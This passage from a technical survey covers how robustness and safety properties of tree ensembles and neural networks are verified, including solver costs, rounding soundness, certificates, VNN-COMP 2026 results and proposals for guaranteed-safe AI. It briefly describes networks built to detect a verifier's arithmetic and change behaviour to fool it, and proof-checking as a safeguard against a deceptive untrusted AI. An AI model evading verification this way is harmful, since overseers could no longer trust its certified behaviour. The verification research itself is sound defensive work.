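*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* found that the time needed to check plain random forests grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both the depth and the number of trees. The forests had 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9, and the six datasets ranged from 178 wines to fraud and malware records cut to 10,000 samples. For each forest, the researchers searched for the size of change that lets an attacker flip about 10% of the correct predictions, and they recorded the solver's time. They used the open-source solver SCIP, running on one processor core, to solve the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues. On the more complex datasets, smaller changes were enough to fool deeper forests,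 so these forests took longer to check even though the regions were smaller. If the size of change were fixed, the growth with depth would probably be steeper.

A second experiment compared eight training methods, including ordinary forests, ordinary boosting and robust versions of both. The researchers tuned each method for accuracy on both clean and altered inputs, then verified all the models for a given dataset at the same distance. Verifying a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset. On each dataset, the slowest method took about 100 times as long as the fastest. Most kinds of forest took about ten times as long as ordinary boosted trees. But tuning chose the depth and number of trees separately for each method, so the forests may have taken longer because they were larger. The researchers believe size explains only part of the difference, but they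 did not test this.

An earlier experiment by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani did hold the size equal. Their models predicted from six inputs whether two vehicles would collide, and their enumeration tool VoTE checked 3,000 test cases for changes of up to 0.05 in every input. These are the total times:

| Trees | Depth | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 56 s | 26 s |
| 25 | 10 | 286 s | 69 s |
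| 20 | 15 | 273 s | 222 s |
| 25 | 15 | 1,651 s | 511 s |

The forests took 1.2 to 4 times as long to verify as boosted ensembles of the same size. On images of digits, with 25 trees of depth 10, they took 15 times as long. Part of this difference may come from CatBoost, the library that trained the boosted models. By default, CatBoost uses the same test at every node on a level, so a tree of depth 10 has at most ten distinct tests, whereas an ordinary tree of that depth can have 1,023. The gap might be smaller for boosted models from other libraries.

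The five extra trees made the forests five to six times slower to verify without making them more accurate. The depth limit is also an unreliable measure of size. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani added noisy copies of the training data, forests with the same limits took 3 to 21 times as long to verify. In the original forests, many branches stopped growing before reaching the limit.

Depth also limits other methods. The pruning method *PINE* took 3.8 seconds for 30 trees of depth 2 and 933 seconds for 30 trees of depth 5. Veritas found exact solutions to far fewer of its stress-test problems as trees grew deeper. The merging method of Chen and colleagues slows down less than MILP as trees are added, but it gives only a bound.

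Memory is a limit mainly for methods that store many partial results at once, such as merging and Silva.

### Features and the size of the region

The number of regions in the six-input vehicle models grew more slowly with each added tree, because the trees share features and their leaves increasingly conflict. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani saw no such slowing in the digit-image models, which have 784 pixels as inputs. They used VoTE to list all the regions for four trees of depth 10, but stopped the run for five trees after 72 hours.

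Verification was much easier, even on far larger models, when the question was restricted. VoTE checked whether changing the pixels in any 5 × 5 window by one grey level could alter the prediction. For an ensemble of 300 boosted trees of depth 5, checking all 10,500 test images took 26 minutes.

A question about a small neighbourhood is easier to answer because few leaves are reachable there. If a model has 1,000 trees, but only 20 have two reachable leaves and the rest have one, at most 2²⁰ combinations remain, or about a million. A global question about 25 trees with 1,024 leaves each starts with about 10⁷⁵ combinations. The number of distinct thresholds is therefore often a better guide to difficulty than the number of trees, and Naik and colleagues prefer it for their counting tool.

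Difficulty also depends on how much the leaf values cancel. If conflicts between leaves barely affect the best total, adding up each tree's best leaf gives an almost exact bound and the search ends quickly. If large positive and negative values offset each other on every real input, the bound stays far too high until the search has fixed the leaf choice in many trees. This difference appeared when VoTE checked that predicted probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Each tree in a forest outputs probabilities, so the sums proved the property in a fraction of a second. Boosted trees output corrections of either sign, and the sums were too loose. VoTE then had to enumerate regions, which took almost two and a half hours for 25 trees of depth 15 on the vehicle data and was infeasible on the digits.

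### Reuse, tuning and hardware

Reusing results from similar searches raises the limit further. The method of Cascioli and colleagues first searches only the features that flipped inputs often change. It chooses these features using up to five batches of 100 inputs, starting with the 5% of features that change most often and expanding the set, to at most 40%, until a statistical test suggests that the restricted search misses few flipped inputs. The restricted search then gets a strict time limit, 0.1 seconds for Veritas and one second for MILP. If it fails, the full search runs.

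On boosted ensembles of 50 trees, about 8% of inputs needed the full search, and MILP ran 1.6 to 5.5 times faster overall. On forests, 22% of inputs needed the full search. Reuse let MILP finish two of the six forest datasets on which it had reached its six-hour limit. On the other four, MILP still left more than three quarters of the inputs unchecked, although these forests had at most 25 trees.

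Reuse can make a measured radius too large, even with the full search as a fallback, because the restricted search may find a flipped input that is not the nearest one.

Tuning can also make verification much faster. VoTE ran up to 12 times faster on digits when it explored the smaller side of each split first, which exposes conflicts earlier. In the 2025 study, the researchers switched off SCIP's preliminary simplification of the problem and set it to focus on finding any valid solution, because they needed only a yes or no at each distance. They also stored the nearest flipped input found so far for each test case, so later rounds could skip settled cases. They do not report how much time these changes saved.

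Parallel hardware works well when there are many inputs to check, since each is a separate problem. A single hard problem gains less. SCIP includes a framework that spreads branch and bound over many processors, but the work grows quickly with the number of trees. In VoTE, adding five trees to depth-10 forests made verification take five times as long. At that rate, a thousand processors with perfect speedup would allow only about 20 more trees in the same time.

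### Sizes used in practice

Firms rarely publish the sizes of their deployed ensembles. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote in 2016 that tree ensembles often have thousands of trees, but gave no source. The malware detector released with EMBER2024 has 500 trees of 64 leaves. The widely used libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and scikit-learn build 100 trees by default.

Tree depth and hardening can put an ensemble out of a verifier's reach even when its tree count is manageable. Local checks on boosted ensembles reach hundreds of trees. Forests are harder because scikit-learn does not limit their depth by default, and MILP already struggled with 25 trees of depth 10. Hardened models can be too difficult even at ordinary sizes. Kantchelian and colleagues could not solve one with 1,000 trees in a day.

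### Thresholds and tolerances in the deployed code

The proofs so far treat thresholds and leaf values as exact real numbers, but deployed code compares and adds rounded numbers. A result proved for the exact ensemble may therefore not hold for the code.

A proof can be wrong if it treats values equal to a threshold differently from the deployed code. XGBoost sends an input left if the feature is below the threshold, while scikit-learn also sends it left if the two are equal. In the worked ensemble, (6, 7) scores 2 under the first rule and −2 under the second, so the proof that the model accepts every input with x1 of at least 6 would fail if the deployed code used the second rule. This matters most for whole-number features such as age, where many people may have a value exactly equal to a threshold.

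Precision can have the same effect. The 32-bit number closest to 0.1 is slightly larger than the 64-bit number closest to 0.1. If code compares a 64-bit input of 0.1 with a 32-bit threshold of 0.1, the input is below the threshold. If the code first converts the input to 32 bits, the two are equal.

The mixed-integer program adds its own error at thresholds because Kantchelian and colleagues use a guard value of 0.0001, which is about as large as the solver's numerical tolerance. For the input (3, 7), the program returns a distance of 2.0001, although a change of 2.00005 flips the prediction. A verifier should therefore subtract the guard value before certifying a radius. This correction can be large relative to the distance being tested, which was only 0.00015 for card-fraud data in the 2025 study. When two thresholds are less than 0.0001 apart, the guard can also skip the whole interval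 between them.

Solvers also accept slight violations of constraints. If a test variable may differ from 0 by 0.00001, a leaf on the wrong side can get that much weight. Over 500 trees whose leaf values differ by 1, this could add 0.005 to the score. These extra solutions can only raise the maximum, so an upper bound stays valid, and scoring a proposed input with the deployed code shows whether the prediction really flips. Rounding errors inside the solver are more dangerous, because a wrong bound could make it discard the case that contains the true maximum. In *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) note that solvers of this kind cannot guarantee that their results are unaffected by accumulated rounding. When they compared two versions of SCIP on 1,047 runs of linear problems, they had to exclude one run because its results were numerically inconsistent.

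### Rounding in long sums

The order in which code adds the leaf values can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.6 gives a tiny positive number when added from left to right, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.6 gives exactly 0. If the model accepts only scores above 0, the two orders lead to different decisions.

*TAO* (2025) gives the standard worst-case error for adding n numbers one after another in 32-bit arithmetic, which is about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 500 trees with leaf values of up to 0.1, that is 0.0015. A proof that the adverse score never exceeds −0.0015 would hold for the deployed code whatever order it adds the trees in, but a proof that the score never exceeds 0 would not.

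VoTE instead copies the arithmetic of the library that trained the model. It uses 32-bit numbers, and for forests it adds up the trees' outputs before dividing by the number of trees, as scikit-learn does. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so adding each tree's highest leaf value this way gives a total at least as high as any the code can produce. Code that divides each tree's output first could give slightly different results.

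Another safeguard is to round the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up, as *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) does. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), which studies neural networks, proves that such an interval contains the result the deployed code computes if that code adds in the same order as the verifier. If the order differs, the result can fall outside the interval. Order also matters for tree ensembles, because merging adds trees in groups and prediction code that uses several processors may do the same.

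Some tools introduce larger errors by rounding. In their tests, Naik and colleagues kept only three decimal places of each leaf value. Rounding to the nearest thousandth can change the difference between two scores by up to 0.001 per tree, or 0.1 for 100 trees. On two datasets they counted differences above 0.05, so the rounding error could be up to twice that threshold. Ahmad and colleagues use one-sided rounding, which avoids missing a sensitive pair in this way.

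### Certificates that others can check

Published proofs can also contain mistakes. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani state that their bounds stay valid after softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities, because softmax is monotone. But raising one class's score lowers the probabilities of the others. For example, a single tree might output the class scores (2, 0) or (0, 2). The highest scores are (2, 2) and the lowest are (0, 0), and softmax turns both into 50% for each class, so the bounds exclude the actual probabilities of 88% and 12%. VoTE's code probably uses a different formula, because its bounds for boosted trees were too loose to prove that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and the printed formula always gives bounds within that range.

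A certificate lets someone else check a result without trusting the solver. SCIP 10.0 can solve mixed-integer linear programs in exact arithmetic and write its reasoning to a file in the VIPR format. Every 32-bit threshold or leaf value is an exact fraction, so SCIP can represent an ensemble without rounding. The file lists the problem, the best solution and a series of steps, each of which can add up multiples of known constraints, round a limit down when everything else in the constraint is a whole number, or combine the results of the two cases of a split. The earlier hand proof for the worked ensemble needs only the first kind of step.

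Hojny and colleagues report that SCIP's exact mode is currently about ten times slower than its default mode. On a standard benchmark with a two-hour limit, the exact mode solved 161 runs and the default mode 342. Checking the certificate takes no longer than solving the problem. One checker is an ordinary C++ program, and another has a formal proof of correctness. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) describes how a checker can replay the branching steps independently of the solver.

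SCIP's certificate begins only after the solver has simplified the problem. *RPX* (2026) notes that VeriPB, a separate proof system, covers this step for programs in which every variable is 0 or 1. SCIP's version also requires whole-number coefficients. An ensemble can meet both conditions if the verifier declares the leaf variables binary and multiplies the leaf values by a large enough power of two. The certificate does not show that the program describes the deployed model, so the verifier still has to check the translation from trees to constraints and allow for rounding in the deployed sum.

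Search tools such as Veritas could also write certificates by listing the boxes left in the queue when a search proves a limit. A checker would only have to confirm that the boxes leave no gaps and then, for each box, add up the trees' highest reachable leaf values.

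## Neural networks: the same methods and where they stop

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. The most common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit is on when its input is positive. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network's output is a linear function of the network's input. A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ such patterns, which correspond to the leaf combinations of a tree ensemble.

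In a tree ensemble, each region is a box with a constant output. In a neural network, the output varies within each region, and the regions are not boxes. A unit switches on where a weighted sum of many features crosses a threshold, so it cuts the input space at a slant. As a result, there can be three units where any two can be on together but all three cannot. The clique method depends on this never happening, so it doesn't carry over to neural networks, but mixed-integer programming and branch and bound do.

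### One unit as a constraint

Take a unit whose input x lies between −2 and 3, and call its output y. A binary variable z records whether the unit is on. Four constraints describe it:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ 3z
- y ≤ x + 2(1 − z)

If z = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = x. If z = 0, the first and third force y = 0. The 3 and the 2 are big-M constants like those in the section on mixed-integer programs, and they come from the range of x, which the verifier has to work out first. If that range doesn't include 0, the unit is called stable, because it is always on or always off, and it needs no binary variable.

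At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the linear relaxation allows z = 0.4. The third constraint then limits y to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and the fourth to 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so y can be as high as 1.2. Across the range of x, the largest y the relaxation allows lies on the line 0.6x + 1.2, which joins the true outputs at the two ends. If the verifier could only bound x between −20 and 30, the relaxation would allow y = 12 at x = 0.

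These errors grow from layer to layer. Suppose a second unit receives 2y − 1, and a third receives the same function of the second unit's output. At x = 0 all three units output 0. The second unit's input ranges from −1 to 5. The error in y raises that input at x = 0 from −1 to 1.4, where the second unit's line allows an output of 2.0. The third unit's output can then reach 3.6. In a real network, the errors of hundreds of units add up at each layer, and the ranges used to set the constants also get looser with depth. A mixed-integer solver can still remove every error by branching, but it may have to branch on thousands of units.

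### Bound propagation

The fastest verifiers bound each unit between two straight lines instead of using a linear solver. The upper line for the unit above is 0.6x + 1.2. The lower line is αx for any α from 0 to 1, because αx never exceeds the unit's output. The verifier works backwards from the network's output. At each unit it substitutes whichever line keeps the bound valid, until the bound is a linear function of the input. The highest value of such a function over a box is easy to compute.

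Let f = ReLU(x) − 2x, with x between −2 and 3. Its true range is −3 to 4, but bounding the two terms separately gives −6 to 7. With the upper line 0.6x + 1.2, f is at most 1.2 − 1.4x, which is highest at x = −2, where it equals 4, the exact maximum. With the lower line αx, f is at least (α − 2)x, which at x = 3 is −6 if α = 0 and −3 if α = 1. The verifier improves α by gradient ascent, and every value it tries gives a valid bound.

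If the bound is still too loose, the verifier splits on a unit. In the case where the unit is on, f is −x. Over the box from −2 to 3, −x reaches 2, although f is never above 0 when the unit is on. The verifier uses the condition x ≥ 0 by adding βx to the function, with β ≥ 0. This term is never negative when x ≥ 0, so the bound stays valid, and setting β = 1 lowers it to 0. In this example the verifier could have shortened the box instead. In a deep network the condition concerns a hidden unit and cuts the box at a slant, so the verifier needs β.

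The tool α,β-CROWN is named after these two sets of numbers. Each step is a series of matrix multiplications, much like running the network, so a GPU can process many cases at once. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the tool also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the bounds, and that for smaller networks it switches to a mixed-integer program whose constants come from bound propagation. Among its rivals, NeuralSAT learns clauses as a logic solver does. PyRAT and CORA push forward through the network a zonotope, which is a set made of a central point plus adjustable amounts of fixed vectors.

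Memory is now a practical limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard implementations must hold all the weights and line coefficients on one GPU. They spread this data over several GPUs, using techniques from the training of large models.

### The state of play in 2026

Before 2020, each group tested its verifier on its own networks. An annual competition now runs all the tools on the same questions and equally priced hardware. One of its benchmarks, ACAS Xu, is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, with ten safety rules to check. When researchers first checked these rules in 2017, each check took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds each, and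 α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds per question.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 questions in the main track. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025, and settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

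| Benchmark | Question | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Safety rules for turn advice | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| cersyve | Safety of a controller in every state | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | about 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| safeNLP | Class of reworded sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small changes to an image | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
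| TinyImageNet | Small changes to an image | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 | Changes to one or more pixels | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | Small changes to an image | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The overall share is a rough guide. The safeNLP network, which has a single hidden layer, accounts for almost a third of the questions, and α,β-CROWN settled 91% of the rest. On the other hand, the people who built the image benchmarks removed questions that simple bound propagation could already prove, so the remaining ones are harder than average. The set of benchmarks changes each year, so the 2025 and 2026 shares can't be compared.

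The number of parameters is an even worse guide to difficulty than the number of trees is for an ensemble. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of the questions about it allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most units stable. Properties that cover a whole input space, like those of the controllers, appear only for networks with a few inputs. This matches the tree ensembles, where global questions were easiest with few features.

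Networks trained to be easy to verify can still be hard to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers for provable robustness and ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about them, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. About 5% of the questions timed out, rising to 14% on the worst model. The best of the six was 85% accurate, but only 60% of its test images had a proof of robustness to changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures were at best 58% and 35%. In the competition, which deliberately included hard cases from these models, the winner settled 38 of 60.

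No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are almost all restricted to +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 questions and did not resolve the other nine.

Vibecheck came second, settling 92% of the questions. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers, while α,β-CROWN gave one.

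### Wrong answers and rounding

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect. One newcomer had 955 incorrect answers, mostly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, and the other five between 1 and 14. These counts include both false properties that a tool declared proved and announced counterexamples that were invalid or missing.

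Ladner and colleagues don't say how many of the errors came from rounding, but some probably did. One benchmark, SAT ReLU, encodes random 3-SAT formulas as networks, much as Kantchelian and colleagues encoded them as tree ensembles. A solution to the formula is an input at which one output is exactly 1 and another is exactly 0, so a tiny rounding error can turn a yes into a no. A deliberately simple tool, which searches for attacks and runs bound propagation but never splits a question into cases, gave 14 wrong answers on this benchmark and none on the others.

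Rounding also makes it hard to decide which tool is right. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it with an input that narrowly failed to qualify, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software that runs the network. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample keeps its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that claimed a proof.

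The winner's one error came on a benchmark built to catch unsound tools, in which the designers hid counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss. Most benchmarks have no such check, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. No other tool found a counterexample, so ACT got full marks. But the designers had already removed every question for which they could find a counterexample, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its 77 extra proofs need independent confirmation.

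Deliberate attacks are a more serious worry. *No Soundness in the Real World*, cited in the last section for its result on intervals, also built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Such networks could fool every verifier the paper tested. Requiring tools to write proofs that a separate program can check would remove some of the risk, and the organisers name this as a long-term goal. But a checked proof about a network in exact arithmetic doesn't cover the same network run with rounding.

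### Comparing two networks

Wei and colleagues left methods for the maximum deviation of neural networks to later work. With a small decision tree as the reference, existing verifiers are enough, because they can bound the network's output over each leaf box, much as for boosted models. But a leaf may cover half the input space, and on a region that large most units are unstable and the bounds are very loose.

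When the reference is itself a network, the verifier can run the two side by side, subtract their outputs and treat the result as a single network. This ignores much of what is known about them. For example, the unit from the beginning of this section and an exact copy of it always have the same output, but the relaxation treats them separately. At x = 0 it can give one an output of 1.2 and the other an output of 0, so it bounds their difference by 1.2 instead of 0.

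A differential method tracks the difference between the two networks through every layer, using the fact that two ReLU outputs never differ by more than their inputs do. If the copy has a weight of 1.01 instead of 1, the two ReLU inputs differ by at most 0.03, and so do the outputs. The method works best when the networks are closely related, such as a model and its compressed or retrained version, and gains little when their weights are unrelated. The same idea helps when one network receives two different inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies it to robustness over the whole input space.

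Until recently, the competition's standard file format could not express a question about two networks. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt, 2026) describes a new version that can, and formally defines what each query means. One new benchmark in 2026 has 50 questions that appear to ask whether pairs of ACAS Xu networks agree, although its designers had not yet supplied a description when the results came out. α,β-CROWN settled all 50, with 46 proofs and 4 counterexamples. These networks have five inputs and 300 units, so the result doesn't show that comparison works for large ones.

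### Verifying a simpler stand-in

Another approach is to verify a simple model that imitates the complex one. If the simple model g differs from the network f by at most e everywhere in the certification set, then f deviates from a reference by at most g's maximum deviation plus e. For example, if g deviates by at most 0.10 and e is 0.05, f deviates by at most 0.15.

The argument fails if e is only the largest error seen on a sample. The network could be far from its stand-in at untested inputs, which are the ones verification is meant to find. So e must be proved, which is a maximum deviation problem between f and g and may be as hard as the original question. The approach is worthwhile if there are many properties to check, because one difficult proof about e then serves for all of them. It can also be worthwhile if the stand-in was built to stay close to the network.

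Researchers who study the insides of language models depend on stand-ins every day. They replace part of a model with a wide network in which only a few units are active at a time, and read off what those units seem to represent. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the values passing between two layers, while a transcoder imitates one of the model's internal blocks. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, first showed that the readings are fragile. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap between the 20 most active units before and after fell to 27% in the worst layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. (The overlap is the number of units in both lists divided by the number in either.)

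They then ran a verifier on the difference between each part of GPT-2 and its stand-in, over small regions meant to contain the effects of swapping in synonyms. In the second layer they could typically prove that the sparse autoencoder was off by less than 1 in every coordinate. Even this error isn't small, since synonyms alone changed the model's own values by about as much. The error grew in later layers, and attacks also found larger errors there, so the growth isn't just due to a weakness of the verifier.

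Training the autoencoder with the verifier in the loop cut the proved error by about 90% in one middle layer, but only two or three of the 20 most active units provably stayed in the top 20. This is partly because a faithful stand-in for the language model has to be as unstable as the model itself, which changed its next-word prediction after 21% of the single-synonym swaps.

### Transformers and language models

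Language models are transformers, which calculate how much each word should attend to every other by multiplying pairs of computed values. Products are harder to bound than ReLUs. If two values each lie between −1 and 1, their product at (0, 0) is 0, but the tightest linear bounds allow anything from −1 to 1. Splitting the ranges also helps less, because a product stays curved however often the verifier splits, while a ReLU is linear once it is known to be on or off. This is probably why the vision transformers in the competition, with about 70,000 parameters, were harder to verify than image networks fifty times their size, although their designers had simplified them by using two or three layers and a normalisation step that is easier to verify.

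Researchers are still working on better bounds for these products. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two families of linear bounds with adjustable parameters, similar to the α above.

Ladner and Althoff also bounded the error of stand-ins for parts of Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. The largest model with reported certificates for its own predictions is GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-2 keeps its prediction of the next word when the numbers that represent the input words change slightly. For 45 of 50 inputs, they certified that the predicted word stayed ahead of the other 19 leading candidates. Against the full vocabulary of about 50,000 entries, they could certify only 20 of the 50.

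These end-to-end results are not proofs in the strict sense. The method replaces the network with a linear approximation, estimates the error of that approximation from sampled inputs, and doubles the estimate for safety. A sound method cannot rely on a sampled error. It is reassuring that attacks found no counterexample in 450 combinations of input and size of change, including some on a much smaller model. However, the changes are only roughly 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so the certificate covers no actual rewording of the input.

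The certificates for attention in GPT-2's first layer need no sampling, and they revealed a difference between two attention heads, the units that determine which parts of the text the model draws on. Earlier research on single inputs had identified both heads as doing the same job of spotting repeated names. Under a very small change, one head provably kept its focus on all 60 prompts, while the other provably did so on only 1.7% of them.

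Both teams got results for parts of a model but not for the whole. Ladner and Althoff constructed a region for each layer from sampled activations and checked the layers one at a time. To verify the entire model, they would have to prove that each layer maps its region into the next layer's region. For the one layer of GPT-2 they report on, the region they could handle was about five times too small. Zhang and colleagues tested a model with 355 million parameters and needed 45 minutes per input to answer one question about its second layer. They certified 41% of cases as stable, while attacks showed that at most 91% could be. Current language models can have thousands of times as many parameters as GPT-2.

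### Proofs from an understanding of the model

A verifier can also start from an explanation of how a model works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on small transformers trained to return the largest number in a short list. They wanted to prove a lower bound on average accuracy over all possible lists, rather than a worst-case guarantee.

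Running the model on every list of four numbers from 0 to 63 takes 64⁴ runs, or about 17 million, and each extra number multiplies the count by 64. The model attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into its output, so a shorter proof can check, for each possible maximum, how much attention the smaller numbers could draw away at worst. This involves far fewer cases than there are lists.

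Gross, Agrawal and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and tested them on models trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was noise, meaning the many small deviations in the weights that are not part of the mechanism and have no pattern to exploit. A proof has to allow for the worst case of each deviation, and these worst cases add up from step to step, much like the errors of the ReLU relaxation.

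Later work has stayed at a small scale. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine permutations of five objects. Its proof ran three times faster than trying every input, and for 45% of the networks it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) extracts the part of a transformer responsible for one task and turns claims about it into problems for a solver. The claims can be checked because they cover a finite set of inputs chosen in advance, but they don't apply to any other input.

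### Why proofs about software are further along

AI systems became good at writing proofs in 2026, but about conventional software rather than learned models. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic (2026) reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) uses language models to write proofs about seL4, an operating-system kernel whose original verification took about 20 person-years.

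Programmers write code in parts that each have a purpose, so a verifier can prove what one function guarantees and reuse that guarantee wherever the function is called. For example, proving that an index always stays within the bounds of a list rules out a whole class of crashes. Learned weights have no such parts, or none that anybody has found in a large model. No one designed the individual units to guarantee anything, so the verifier must either discover a useful statement to prove or check the cases exhaustively. A better verifier would help with the discovery, but it can't help where no short proof exists. Complexity theorists expect that some safe networks, like some safe tree ensembles, have no short proof of safety.

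AI can still contribute to the verification of networks by working on the ordinary software and mathematics around them. Vibecheck is one example, and Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to write their theorems in Lean, a proof checker. The Lean proofs confirm the theory behind the method, but not the verifier's code or the arithmetic it runs on. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proves properties of the fixed computations that surround a language model, not of the model itself, and lists whatever depends on the model's judgement as an assumption.

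### Could proofs assure large AI systems?

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) think proofs could do much more. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

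A powerful but untrusted AI could design a controller, program or plan and deliver it with a proof, so nobody would need to verify the weights of a giant network. People would need to trust only the checker and the two descriptions. The software proofs of 2026 already work this way, because the check doesn't depend on whether the author understood the code or was trying to deceive anyone. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm never happens. If monitoring shows that the world no longer matches the model, the system can switch to a simple fallback already proved safe.

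Critics reply that the two descriptions are the hard part. Andrew Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, and that for the physical world they can at best give guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. As provers improve, the safety of the system depends more on what the approximation leaves out.

The competition benchmarks offer some evidence for this. ACAS Xu has five inputs with a clear physical meaning, so aviation engineers could write sensible rules for it. The safeNLP benchmark includes a classifier that should recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, and no formula defines all the ways to ask that. The benchmark's designers therefore generated rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around them. α,β-CROWN settled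 all the resulting verification problems, but its proofs don't cover the language model that produced the numbers or any rewording that falls outside the box, so they don't show that the chatbot will admit to being a machine when asked.

Dalrymple and colleagues can answer that a specification doesn't have to be complete to be worth proving, and that an imperfect world model can be made cautious by allowing for more outcomes than will occur. This is convincing for systems with a narrow job, such as a controller for part of a power grid, because engineers already use such models and know roughly how wrong they are. It is much less convincing for a general assistant, because its harms depend on what millions of people do with its answers, and nobody has a model that predicts their behaviour. Requiring proofs against a model cautious enough to cover every possibility would probably rule out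 most useful answers along with the dangerous ones.
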